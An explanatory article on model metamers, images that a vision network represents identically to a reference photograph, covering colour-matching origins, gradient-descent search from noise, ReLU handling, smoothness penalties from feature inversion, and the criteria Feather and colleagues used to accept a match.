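# Model metamers: finding different images that a vision network represents identically

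## What a model metamer is

A model metamer is an input that differs physically from a reference input but produces the same, or nearly the same, activations at a chosen stage of a neural network. In vision research, the reference is usually a photograph. The differences between the photograph and its metamer show researchers what information the network has discarded by that stage.

A person can name a chair from any side and in most kinds of light, and a network that recognises chairs has to disregard viewpoint and lighting too. Networks trained on such tasks have become the leading scientific models of human vision and hearing, and a good model ought to disregard what people disregard. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, note that researchers had lacked a general way to check this without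 first forming a specific hypothesis. An experimenter could add noise to an image or shift it slightly and see whether the network's answer changed, but that tests only for failures someone has already thought of. With metamers, a computer searches for an input that the network represents in the same way as the reference, and people then look at the result.

### Two lights that look alike

The idea of a metamer comes from the study of colour. The spectrum of light reaching the eye is its power at each wavelength, from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. Daytime colour vision depends on three classes of light-sensitive cell, the cones, each most sensitive to a different part of that range. *Colorimetry*, a handbook chapter by Brainard and Stockman, describes cones as photon counters. A photon's wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs it, but not the effect it has once absorbed. A single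 cone can therefore give the same output for a dim light that it absorbs well and a brighter light that it absorbs badly. People see colour by comparing the outputs of the three classes.

The eye reduces the spectrum of light at each point to three numbers. *Color constancy in real-world settings* explains that many different spectra therefore produce the same three numbers. Two lights with different spectra that look the same are called metamers.

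Suppose light comes in only four wavelength bands, so four numbers describe any light completely. In a simplified eye, cone A adds up the power in bands 1 and 2, cone B adds up bands 2 and 3, and cone C adds up bands 3 and 4.

| Light (bands 1, 2, 3, 4) | Cone A | Cone B | Cone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The even light (2, 2, 2, 2) and the uneven light (3, 1, 3, 1) are metamers for this eye. Subtracting the even light from the uneven one leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). Each cone adds one +1 and one −1, so the difference cancels in all three cones. The light (3, 3, 1, 1) has the same total power, but its difference from the even light does not cancel in all three cones, so the eye can tell them apart.

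Any multiple of (1, −1, 1, −1) cancels in the same way, so all the lights that match (2, 2, 2, 2) have the form (2 + t, 2 − t, 2 + t, 2 − t). No band can hold negative power, so t runs from −2 to 2. The matching lights therefore form a line segment from (0, 4, 0, 4) to (4, 0, 4, 0).

Colour science uses the same calculation with more bands. Brainard and Stockman write it as r = Rb, where b is the list of powers in the spectrum, R is a table with one row of sensitivities for each class of cone, and r is the list of three cone responses. Two lights b and b′ match when Rb = Rb′, or equivalently R(b − b′) = 0. The differences that satisfy this equation form the null space of R. Wandell (2015) points out that the difference between two metamers must be negative somewhere in the spectrum. Cone sensitivities are never negative, so extra power in some bands has to come with less power in others.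 A spectrum sampled every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 has 31 numbers, and it can change in 28 independent directions without changing the three cone responses.

Whether two lights are metamers depends on the observer. If the toy eye had a fourth cone that responded only to band 1, that cone would give 2 for the even light and 3 for the uneven one, so the lights would no longer match. Removing a cone adds matches. Without cone C, the eye cannot distinguish (2, 2, 2, 2) from (2, 2, 2, 5), and every pair that matched before still matches. Similarly, Brainard and Stockman report that people who lack one of the three classes of cone accept all the colour matches that people with normal vision make.

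### From colour to networks

Isaac Newton noticed that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single wavelength. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* gives this history and dates the perceptual sense of the word "metamer" to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Thomas Young proposed three kinds of receptor in the retina, and James Clerk Maxwell later made the first careful measurements of colour matching. Maxwell observed that colours identical in appearance may differ greatly in their optical make-up (quoted in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*). Physiologists took more than a century to confirm the three classes of cone by experiment, so colour matching had shown what information the eye discards long before anyone could inspect the mechanism. Vision scientists later applied the same reasoning to texture and to peripheral vision, which is the subject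 of *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019). *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) extends the reasoning to what people retain of a whole scene. In 2019 *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied the same approach to deep networks for images and speech under the name "model metamers". The 2023 study by Feather and colleagues extended the work to many more networks.

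For a network, the image takes the place of the spectrum. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the one it receives. A stage is any point where a researcher chooses to read the activations, such as the output of a layer or a block of layers.

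Write f(x) for the activations that an image x produces at the chosen stage. An image x′ is a model metamer of the reference image x at that stage if

f(x′) = f(x), with x′ ≠ x.

The metamer set of x at that stage is the preimage of f(x), the set of all inputs whose activations equal f(x). It trivially includes the reference image. In the toy eye, it is the line segment from (0, 4, 0, 4) to (4, 0, 4, 0). In practice, "equal" means very closely matched, because a computer search approaches the reference's activations without reaching them exactly.

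Some later papers add conditions to the definition. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) requires a metamer to differ from the reference in content, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a synthetic input that a computer has optimised to match. Neither condition is essential. A metamer can look just like its reference, and at early stages it often does. The input can also be something other than an image. Feather and colleagues also made metamers of speech recordings, the paper on graph networks applies the idea to graphs, and *MAME* uses the word for physically different inputs that any system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent.

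Unlike with cones, the changes that leave most networks' responses the same depend on the starting image. The toy eye only adds, so the change (1, −1, 1, −1) has no effect on its response, whatever light it starts from. Most networks contain steps that do more than add and multiply by fixed weights. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. It turns both −3 and −1 into 0, which removes the difference of 2 between them, but it leaves 1 and 3 unchanged, so the same difference remains. A change that has no effect when added to one photograph may therefore alter the network's response when added to another, so researchers have to search for metamers afresh for each reference image.

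### Why metamer sets grow with depth

In a feedforward network each stage receives its input only from the stage before it. Let f₁(x) be the activations at the first stage and f₂(x) those at the second. The second stage applies some fixed computation g to whatever the first produces, so f₂(x) = g(f₁(x)). If x′ is a metamer of x at the first stage, then f₁(x′) = f₁(x), and therefore

f₂(x′) = g(f₁(x′)) = g(f₁(x)) = f₂(x).

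The same reasoning applies to the third stage and every later one, so once two images produce identical activations, no later computation can recover the difference between them. If the network is a classifier, it must therefore give the metamer and the reference the same label.

Two inputs that match at a later stage can still differ at an earlier one. If the toy eye has a second stage that adds the three cone responses together, the lights (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 1, 1) produce (4, 4, 4) and (6, 4, 2) at the cones, but both produce 12 at the second stage, so they are metamers only there. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where a metamer and its reference generally had different activations at stages before the matched one.

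Every metamer at one stage is thus a metamer at all later stages, so the set of metamers can grow from one stage to the next but cannot shrink. It stays the same when the next computation is reversible. Wandell shows this for colour in *How wavelength becomes color*, where replacing the three cone responses with three reversible mixtures of them does not change which lights match. The set can grow when the next computation merges different inputs, as a ReLU does with negative numbers, or as a pooling step does when it keeps only the average of several neighbouring values.

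In ResNet50, one of the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, the first layer turns the 150,528 numbers of the input into 802,816 activations, which is enough to keep all the information in the image. Near the end, an averaging step leaves only 2,048. Around almost any image there must then be at least 148,480 independent directions in which a small enough change leaves all 2,048 activations exactly as they were. Any system that reduces a photograph to the word "chair" has to lose nearly all the information in it, so whether this loss is a flaw depends on which changes the network ignores and whether those changes would matter to people.

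The guarantee depends on how the network is wired. ResNet50 has shortcuts that carry activations around some of its layers, so a match inside one branch would not control what arrives through the other. Feather and colleagues therefore made metamers only at stages where all the branches rejoin. The guarantee also depends on how close the match is, since later layers can magnify a small leftover difference.

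### Invariance and sensitivity

An invariance is a change of input that leaves the network's activations, or its decision, unchanged. The traditional definition starts from a known family of transformations. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), which revisits Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch's 1947 work on how a nervous system might recognise a shape wherever it appears, gives the modern form. A representation Φ is invariant to a group of transformations G if Φ(g·x) = Φ(x) for every g in G, where g·x is the transformed input. For example, G might be all shifts of an image to the left or right.

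One way to build such a representation is to measure some feature of every transformed version of the input and take the average. Consider a row of four pixels that shifts in a loop, so that a pixel moving off one end reappears at the other, and let the feature be the brightness of the first pixel. For (8, 0, 0, 0), the average over the four possible shifts is 2, and it stays 2 however far the bright pixel moves. But the average is also 2 for (2, 2, 2, 2) and (5, 1, 2, 0), which are not shifted copies of the original. The designer wanted the representation to ignore position, but it ignores everything except overall brightness. It would still score perfectly on a test with shifted images. Its metamer set contains every input with the same average, not only the shifted copies, so searching that set can reveal invariances that nobody intended or suspected.

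Sensitivity is how much a change in the input alters the activations or the decision. For the toy eye, it is the size of the change in the cone responses divided by the size of the change in the light, both measured as straight-line distances. The ratio is 0 for a change along (1, −1, 1, −1). Adding one unit of power to band 1 alone changes the responses by (1, 0, 0), a ratio of 1, and adding one unit to every band changes them by (2, 2, 2), a ratio of about 1.7. Invariance is the case where the ratio is 0, so the same function can be invariant to some changes and sensitive to others.

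Knowing a system's metamers does not tell us how sensitive it is to the differences it can detect, however. If cone C became ten times as responsive, the toy eye would have the same metamers but ten times the sensitivity to band 4. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* makes the same point about human colour vision: the reduction to three dimensions predicts which lights will look identical, but not how easily people will distinguish lights that do not match. A network can therefore differ from human perception by ignoring something that people notice or by reacting strongly to something that people barely see, and evidence of one difference is not evidence of the other.

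### Four sets of images

To compare a network with people, Feather and colleagues start from a single reference image and consider four sets of images around it.

| | Same class as the reference | No difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Images that people put in the same category | Images that people cannot tell apart from the reference |
| Network | Images that the network puts in the same category | Images that produce the same activations at the chosen stage: the model metamers |

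In each row, the set on the right lies inside the set on the left. People who cannot tell two pictures apart will give them the same name, and a network whose activations for two pictures match at some stage will give them the same label. No such rule connects the two rows, so experiments are needed to find out how the network's sets overlap with the human ones.

The metamer method mainly tests whether a network's metamers stay in the category that people assign to the reference image. If the reference is a photograph of a bird and the network discards only information that people don't need to recognise birds, then people should still recognise every one of its metamers, at every stage, as a bird. If a metamer looks like noise to people, the network has at least one invariance that human recognition lacks. Because metamer sets grow with depth, the first stage at which this happens suggests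 where in the network its invariances begin to differ from those of people. A network that passes the test could still differ from people, who might recognise birds in pictures that the network gets wrong.

Feather and colleagues do not require metamers to be indistinguishable from the reference to a human viewer. A network trained only to name objects may reasonably discard details that people can see but do not need for naming. By contrast, an adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people cannot tell it apart from the reference, but the network puts it in a different category.

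Researchers can explore the two human sets only by showing people images and recording their answers. Nobody has enough access to a brain's internal responses to generate human metamers from them. All of a network's weights and activations are available, so a computer can use them to construct the network's metamers directly.

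## Searching for a metamer by adjusting pixels

A researcher who has a network's weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the activations at any stage. A computer can repeat that calculation thousands of times, adjusting the pixels after each one, until an arbitrary image produces the same activations as a photograph. Before starting, the researcher has to decide which activations to match.

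### Choosing what to match

Feather and colleagues match every activation at the chosen stage. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so matching it means matching the output of each filter at each position.

A search could match fewer numbers, but the result would reveal less about the network. Suppose a search on the toy eye matched only cone A, whose response to the even light (2, 2, 2, 2) is 4. It might return the light (4, 0, 0, 9), which also gives 4 at cone A but gives 0 and 9 at the other two cones. This light shows what cone A ignores, but the eye as a whole easily distinguishes it from the even light. Later stages are also no longer guaranteed to match, because the next stage takes input from all three cones. Matching only the network's final label would be looser still, since any image the network gives that label would qualify.

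Partial matches can answer narrower questions. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) matched only a central patch of five by five positions in each layer of a network, to see how much of the photograph those units respond to. In some cases the area was much smaller than the network's connections would allow. The early layers of their network process the image in two separate streams, and they also matched the filters in each stream separately. Images reconstructed from one stream contained mostly coarse colour, while images from the other contained mostly fine differences in brightness. Other researchers adjust an image to raise the response of a single unit. The resulting image shows what drives the unit, but it is not a metamer because it is not matched to a target photograph.

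The search can also target the activations of more than one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* generates metamers from a group of networks together to capture what their representations share. An image that matched the reference in every network would belong to all of their metamer sets, so an invariance found in only one network could not shape it.

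The matched stage also has to be one where all the network's branches have rejoined. Suppose a block receives the pair (3, 1) and has a skip connection, which carries its input forward unchanged. The other branch computes ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, and the block adds 2 to both numbers to give (5, 3). The input (7, 5) also produces 2 in that branch, but the block outputs (9, 7). A search that matched only that branch could return (7, 5), and every later stage would receive the wrong numbers.

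### Moving the pixels

The search starts from random noise. Feather and colleagues draw each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 95 per cent of the values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the image looks like faint grain on a mid-grey background.

The computer passes the photograph through the network once and stores its activations at the chosen stage, A. It then passes the noise image through the same network to obtain A′, and measures the mismatch as

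‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 0 when the two lists are identical and 1 when every number in A′ is zero. Dividing by ‖A‖ means that a given ratio represents the same proportional error whether the activations at that stage are large or small.

Next, the computer works backwards through the layers to find the derivative of this mismatch with respect to each pixel, which shows whether making that pixel slightly brighter would increase or reduce the mismatch, and by how much. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, then repeats the calculation on the new image. This is gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks, except that here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The method works at any stage that the network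 reaches through differentiable operations, even if the network has no classifier. Vision networks usually rescale an image's colour channels before the first layer. Feather and colleagues count this rescaling as part of the network, so the calculation includes its derivatives too.

They also limit how much the image can change in one step. At first, the length of the change to the whole image (its L2 norm, measured as above) can be at most 1. They halve this limit after every 3,000 steps and stop after 24,000 steps, so the limit is 1/128 for the last 3,000.

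For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph. In the last period, the corresponding change is about 0.00002. The search can still move far from the noise, because the limits for all 24,000 steps add up to nearly 6,000, and no image on the 0-to-1 scale is more than about 194 from uniform mid-grey. The steps are large at first so that the search can cover the distance, then shrink so that it can settle without overshooting.

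Generating a metamer of one image or sound takes between five minutes and two hours on a graphics processor, depending on the network and the stage, according to Feather's *model_metamers_pytorch*, the public code for the study. The study used 400 photographs, so a full set of metamers for one stage of one network would take a single processor between 33 hours and 33 days. The code's instructions recommend far fewer steps, such as 400, for debugging and quick evaluation.

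### Why the search starts from noise

The search has to start from an image other than the reference photograph, because starting from the photograph would make the mismatch zero and the image would never change. The starting image influences which member of the metamer set the search finds.

Feather and colleagues started the search from white noise, in which every pixel value is independent of the others, to sample the metamers as broadly as possible without favouring any class of object. A search could also start from another photograph. If the reference shows a chair, a researcher could start with a dog and look for a small change that gives the dog image the chair's activations. Such images exist and are called adversarial examples. But starting from a dog and keeping the change small biases the search towards a result that people will not call a chair.

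The toy eye shows how the search's result retains part of its starting point. The target is the cone responses to (2, 2, 2, 2), which are (4, 4, 4), and the search starts from the light (3, 2, 1, 0). Its cone responses are (5, 3, 1), so the errors are +1, −1 and −3. If the mismatch is half the squared error, which gives the same search direction as the ratio above, each band's derivative is the sum of the errors of the cones it feeds. Band 1 feeds only cone A and gets 1. Band 2 feeds cones A and B and gets 1 − 1 = 0. Band 3 gets −1 − 3 = −4, and band 4 gets −3. Subtracting a quarter of each derivative from the light gives the first step below.

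| | Light (bands 1, 2, 3, 4) | Cones A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 1) |
| After one step | (2.75, 2, 2, 0.75) | (4.75, 4, 2.75) |
| End of the search | (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (4, 4, 4) |

The search ends at a true metamer of the even light. Band 1 minus band 2 plus band 3 minus band 4 is 2 in every row but 0 for the even light. This quantity measures how much of the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) the light contains, and the eye's responses do not depend on that pattern. Changing the amount would not affect the mismatch, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent leaves the amount unchanged. The search corrects everything the eye detects but keeps the starting light's amount of this pattern, so starting with a different amount would have led to a different metamer.

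The same thing happens at each step of the search in a deep network. If a small change to the image doesn't affect the activations, the search doesn't make that change. Which changes have no effect depends on the current image, so no one-line formula gives the final image from the starting one. But noise that doesn't affect the activations tends to stay in the image. This helps explain why many of the metamers that Feather and colleagues made from late stages look like noise.

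The metamer's noisy appearance depends on the method, in that a different starting image would have produced a different picture. But the network responds to the noisy picture almost exactly as it does to the photograph, however the computer found it. The search doesn't show how common such pictures are among all the network's metamers, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample them uniformly. They think this cannot explain why people fail to recognise the metamers, but it could affect comparisons between networks if the search were more likely to find the peculiar invariances of one network than those of another. They know of no reason to expect this and no obvious way to rule it out.

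### Units that stay at zero

Gradient descent has trouble at stages that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs but 0 for negative ones, because a small change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. A unit that is at zero when it should be active therefore contributes nothing to the gradient used to adjust the pixels.

Consider a stage with three inputs and two units,

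u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₃).

The reference is (1, 1, 1), which gives activations of 2 and 1. The search starts from (1, −0.8, −0.5). At that point, the first unit's input and activation are both 0.2, and the second unit has an input of −0.5 and an activation of 0.

The first unit is too low by 1.8 and its derivative is 1, so the search raises x₁ and x₂ by equal amounts until they add up to 2, at 1.9 and 0.1. The second unit is too low by 1, but its derivative is 0. The error multiplied by the derivative is therefore zero, and the search never moves x₃. The search ends at (1.9, 0.1, −0.5) with activations of 2 and 0, leaving a mismatch of 1/√5, or about 45 per cent.

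Feather and colleagues found it hard to match ReLU stages because a noise image leaves many units at zero. In a real network each pixel affects many units, so changes made to match an active unit may also switch on an inactive one, but only by chance. They adopted a remedy from *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, which is to use a derivative of 1 for every input, including negative ones, when working backwards through the ReLU at the matched stage.

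In the toy stage, the error of 1 at the second unit now reaches x₃. If each step changes an input by a tenth of its derivative, x₃ climbs from −0.5 to 0 over the first five steps. The unit's activation stays at zero during these steps, so this part of the mismatch does not improve. After that the unit becomes active, and x₃ continues up to 1.

| | Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Activations (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|
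| Reference | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Start | (1, −0.8, −0.5) | (0.2, 0) |
| End, ordinary derivative | (1.9, 0.1, −0.5) | (2, 0) |
| End, derivative of 1 | (1.9, 0.1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The result, (1.9, 0.1, 1), is a true metamer of (1, 1, 1). The remedy changes only the directions in which the search moves. The ReLU still turns negative numbers into zero when the network computes its activations, so the final image has to match the reference in the unmodified network. The remedy also does not force the search to reproduce numbers that the ReLU has discarded. If the reference had left the second unit at zero, any negative x₃ would already have matched, so the error would have been zero and x₃ would have stayed where it was.

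Again, the metamer that the search finds depends on where it starts. The stage's response depends on the sum of x₁ and x₂ but not on the difference between them, so the search leaves the difference at 1.8. Starting from (0.3, 0.5, −0.5), where the difference is −0.2, the same search would end at (0.9, 1.1, 1).

Feather and colleagues leave the derivatives of all earlier ReLU layers at 0 for negative inputs. An activation at the matched stage usually depends on several units in an earlier layer, so if one of those units has a derivative of 0, the activation's error can normally reach the pixels through the others. At the matched stage itself, each unit's error has to pass through that unit's own ReLU.

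### The method's origin in feature inversion

The method is older than the name "model metamer". In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted random noise by gradient descent until the network's activations approached those for a photograph. Feather and colleagues later tested the penalties used in that visualisation work. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite a 1986 conference paper by R. J. Williams on inverting a network by passing errors back to its input, along with several similar algorithms from the 1990s. None of this earlier work dealt with the large image networks that became standard after 2012.

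Researchers call this feature inversion, and they used it to reconstruct images. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked how much of a photograph could be recovered from its activations alone. They inverted each of the 20 layers of a close copy of AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising objects, using 100 photographs it had not been trained on. The first few layers kept nearly everything. All the convolutional layers kept enough to reconstruct a recognisable photograph, though the results grew fuzzier with depth. The last layers no longer keep a map of positions, and inverting them produced parts of the object in new arrangements. A photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and at different sizes.

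Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times for the same photograph and noted that the network represented every result almost identically to the original. The results were effectively model metamers, though they were not called that. Mahendran and Vedaldi treated the variety among them as evidence of the network's invariances, but they judged the images by eye and did not measure whether people could recognise them.

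*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a second network to turn activations back into the original photograph. Once trained, this network produces a reconstruction in about 5 milliseconds. The method also works where gradient descent cannot, for instance with image descriptors that have no derivatives or with recordings from a real brain. But the second network is trained to match the photograph, not its activations, so a reconstruction may be a good guess at the original without being a metamer. Gradient descent is slower, but it has an advantage for testing a network's invariances because it directly reduces the difference between the two images' activations.

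### Penalties on unnatural images

Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised the mismatch and also added penalties that favoured images with some properties of photographs. A network trained to name objects may discard much of an image's fine statistical structure, and they wanted to restore some of it to make the results easier to interpret.

One penalty discourages extreme pixel values. With the average value subtracted from the image, it is

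R_range(x) = Σ xᵢ⁶,

where the sum runs over all pixels. The sixth power makes the penalty mild within the normal range and severe outside it. Doubling a pixel's distance from the average multiplies its cost by 64.

The other penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. If x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, it is

R_smooth(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2).

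The exponent β controls how much a single sharp jump counts relative to several small ones. In a row of four pixels, only the horizontal differences matter.

| Row of pixels | Cost with β = 1 | Cost with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual ramp (0, 1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Sharp edge (0, 0, 3, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| Alternating (0, 3, 0, 3) | 9 | 27 |

Both settings penalise the alternating row, which resembles noise. With β = 1, the penalty for an edge is no larger than for a ramp, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that their reconstructions then developed isolated spikes. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, and they accepted the blurring.

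Apart from a constant that sets the scale of the image, the complete quantity to minimise is

‖A − A′‖² / ‖A‖² + λ_range R_range(x′) + λ_smooth R_smooth(x′),

where x′ is the image under construction and the two weights λ control the strength of the penalties. Squaring the mismatch makes no difference to which images match exactly. The penalties do, because the search now minimises a sum, and the image with the lowest sum need not be a metamer.

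Feather and colleagues leave such penalties out of their main procedure, arguing that they defeat the purpose of the test. The toy stage shows why. All the metamers of (1, 1, 1) have the form (1 + s, 1 − s, 1) as long as the stage's inputs stay positive. If the three inputs are treated as a row of pixels, the smoothness penalty with β = 2 is 4s² + s² = 5s², which is lowest when s = 0. A tiny weight on smoothness would therefore move the search from (1.9, 0.1, 1) to (1, 1, 1), the reference itself. The stage's output would still not depend on the difference between x₁ and x₂, but the image would no longer reveal this. People might then recognise the image only because of the penalty.

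One argument for penalties is that networks learn from photographs, so it is more informative to ask what they ignore among realistic images than among all possible arrangements of pixels. Feather and colleagues grant that keeping the search close to natural examples probably has useful applications. But they wanted to find out whether a network reproduces the properties of a biological sensory system on its own, without the help of a separate rule about photographs. They add that it is not obvious what such a rule would be for sounds. A search through an image generator imposes a much stronger preference for natural images than either of these penalties.

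When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the penalty's weight, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. They concluded that the network confuses photographs with very unnatural images. Feather and colleagues later tested a similar finding in an experiment with human observers.

### What penalties cost in accuracy

A penalty can also prevent the search from matching the activations. If the toy reference is (1, 1, 3), its activations are 2 and 3, and its smoothest exact metamer is (0.6, 1.4, 3), which has a penalty of 3.2. But a search that minimises the sum of the squared errors and the smoothness penalty, weighted equally, settles on (1, 1.4, 2.2), where the total is 1.6. This row of pixels is smoother, but its activations are 2.4 and 2.2, so it doesn't match the reference exactly.

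Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this trade-off. They increased the weight on smoothness tenfold, then tenfold again, and recorded the error at every layer as a percentage of the average distance between the activations for two photographs.

| Weight on smoothness | First ReLU layer | Third ReLU layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 16.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 45.2% | 26.9% | 8.5% |

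With the strongest penalty, the reconstruction's distance from its target at the first ReLU layer was nearly half that of an unrelated photograph. At the last layer, the penalty raised the error by only about three percentage points. Early layers still carry fine detail that a smooth image cannot reproduce, but late layers have discarded most of it, so smooth images can still come close to the target.

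For their illustrations, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the weakest penalty on the early layers, the middle one on the next group and the strongest on the later layers. They chose these partly by how the pictures looked, because they wanted visually meaningful results. This is reasonable for reconstruction, but in a test of whether people can recognise metamers, it would bias the stimuli towards being recognisable.

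Feather and colleagues separately generated metamers of AlexNet with both penalties, to test whether encouraging smoothness could improve them. They tried three smoothness weights, each ten times the last. With the largest weight, only 2 of the 400 metamers from the first ReLU stage met their criteria for an acceptable match. Among other things, these criteria require a metamer to be closer to its reference than random pairs of images are to each other. They therefore had to choose the weight separately for each stage, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done.

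With the penalties and the usual limit on step size, the images came out greyer than expected, so Feather and colleagues added a condition in which the first limit was 16 times larger, to give the penalties the best chance of helping. They set the weight of the range penalty by trying values on a few examples and keeping the one that seemed to make the images most recognisable. Despite this tuning, the metamers that passed tended to match their references less closely than metamers made without penalties. The penalties made them somewhat easier for people to recognise, but they were still far less recognisable than photographs.

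### Penalties that make metamers differ

A penalty need not favour natural images. In *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers* (2026), Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues used penalties to reveal invariances that a search from noise had missed. Their model was much simpler than a deep network and simulated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. A single filter compares the centre of a small region with its surroundings, and a second step adjusts the strength of the response. The model responds to medium-sized detail but not to overall brightness or to very coarse or very fine variation.

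They first made two metamers of a photograph of Albert Einstein in the standard way, starting from two independent samples of noise. The two metamers looked the same, although their pixels differed about as much as those of the other pairs in the demonstration. The difference was in fine noise, and people are bad at telling one sample of fine noise from another.

Broderick and colleagues then generated metamers in pairs, using a search that rewarded differences between the two images in each pair. Rewarding a large difference on a measure of how unlike two images look produced one Einstein with a darker face and one with a brighter face. Rewarding a difference in coarse variation produced an image with a broad diagonal grating across it. Rewarding a difference in vertical structure gave one image more vertical structure and the other more horizontal. The model's responses to all of these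 images matched its responses to the original photograph.

Sampling pixel values broadly with white noise therefore does not necessarily produce a wide range of appearances. The standard search barely revealed the model's insensitivity to coarse variation, because white noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies and only a small part of it is coarse. A researcher who used only that search would probably have concluded that all of this model's metamers look alike to people.

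## Checking that the match is good enough

The search never makes an image's activations exactly equal to the photograph's, so researchers need a rule for how close an image must come to count as a metamer. If the rule is too loose, it will admit images that the network represents differently from the photograph, and people's failure to recognise those images would reveal nothing about what the network ignores. Feather and colleagues tried to improve on earlier visualisation work by setting two explicit criteria. The activations have to match better than chance on three measures, and the network has to put the metamer in the same class as the photograph.

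### Three measures of a match

One of the measures is the signal-to-noise ratio, which restates the mismatch that the search minimises. If x is the list of activations for the photograph and y the list for the candidate, the ratio in decibels is

SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ].

The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels equals −20 times the base-10 logarithm of the normalised error ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖. An error of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels and an error of 0.01 to 40, so a higher ratio means a closer match.

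Suppose the photograph produces the activations (2, 1), whose squares add up to 5. A candidate image that produces (1.9, 1.1) misses each activation by 0.1, so its squared errors add up to 0.02. Its normalised error is √(0.02/5), or about 0.063, and its signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀ 250, or about 24 decibels. A candidate that produces (4, 2) misses by 2 and 1, so its squared errors add up to 5. This gives a normalised error of 1 and a ratio of 0 decibels, the same as for an image that left both units at zero.

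The other two measures are correlations, which do not change when one list doubles, so they do not distinguish (4, 2) from (2, 1). Pearson's R² measures how closely a straight line relates the two lists. Spearman's ρ replaces each activation with its rank in its list and then correlates the ranks. With only two activations, any candidate with the larger number first would get a perfect score on both, so a longer reference list, (10, 11, 12, 15), shows the differences better.

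| Candidate | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's R² | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10.1, 10.9, 12.1, 14.9) | 1 | 0.998 | 41.7 dB |
| (20, 22, 24, 30) | 1 | 1 | 0 dB |
| (14, 13, 12, 9) | −1 | 1 | 10.2 dB |

The doubled candidate gets perfect correlations, and only the signal-to-noise ratio shows the mismatch. Doubling can matter a great deal to the next stage. A unit that computes ReLU(u − 20) outputs 0 for an activation of 15 but 10 for an activation of 30, although a unit that computes ReLU(u − 40) outputs 0 for both. The last candidate reverses the pattern, so the units that should be most active are the least active. Spearman's ρ detects the reversal, but R² does not, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. The signal-to-noise ratio is higher than for the doubled list because all four numbers are still roughly the right size.

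### Better than a million random pairs

A correlation of 0.9 may indicate a close match at one stage but not at another, where any two photographs correlate that well. Feather and colleagues therefore calculated the same three measures for 1,000,000 random pairs of images from the training data. The results form a null distribution of the scores that unrelated images reach by chance. The researchers excluded a metamer from the experiment unless it fell outside this distribution on all three measures at the matched stage. The comparison needs no labels, so it works equally well for networks that do not classify anything.

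For HMAX, an older, hand-designed model of object recognition inspired by cells in the visual cortex, Feather and colleagues made an exception and used only the signal-to-noise ratio. They found that after the model's third stage, activations for random pairs of images became strongly correlated, because the patches of natural images built into the model differ in offset and scale. Suppose three units usually produce about 100, 10 and 50. One photograph might give (101, 12, 49) and an unrelated one (98, 9, 52). Their Pearson correlation is 0.997, because the first unit always responds most and the second least, so even a perfect metamer could score only 0.003 higher. The signal-to-noise ratio for the unrelated pair is also high, at about 27 decibels, but it has no upper limit, so a very close match can still score much higher.

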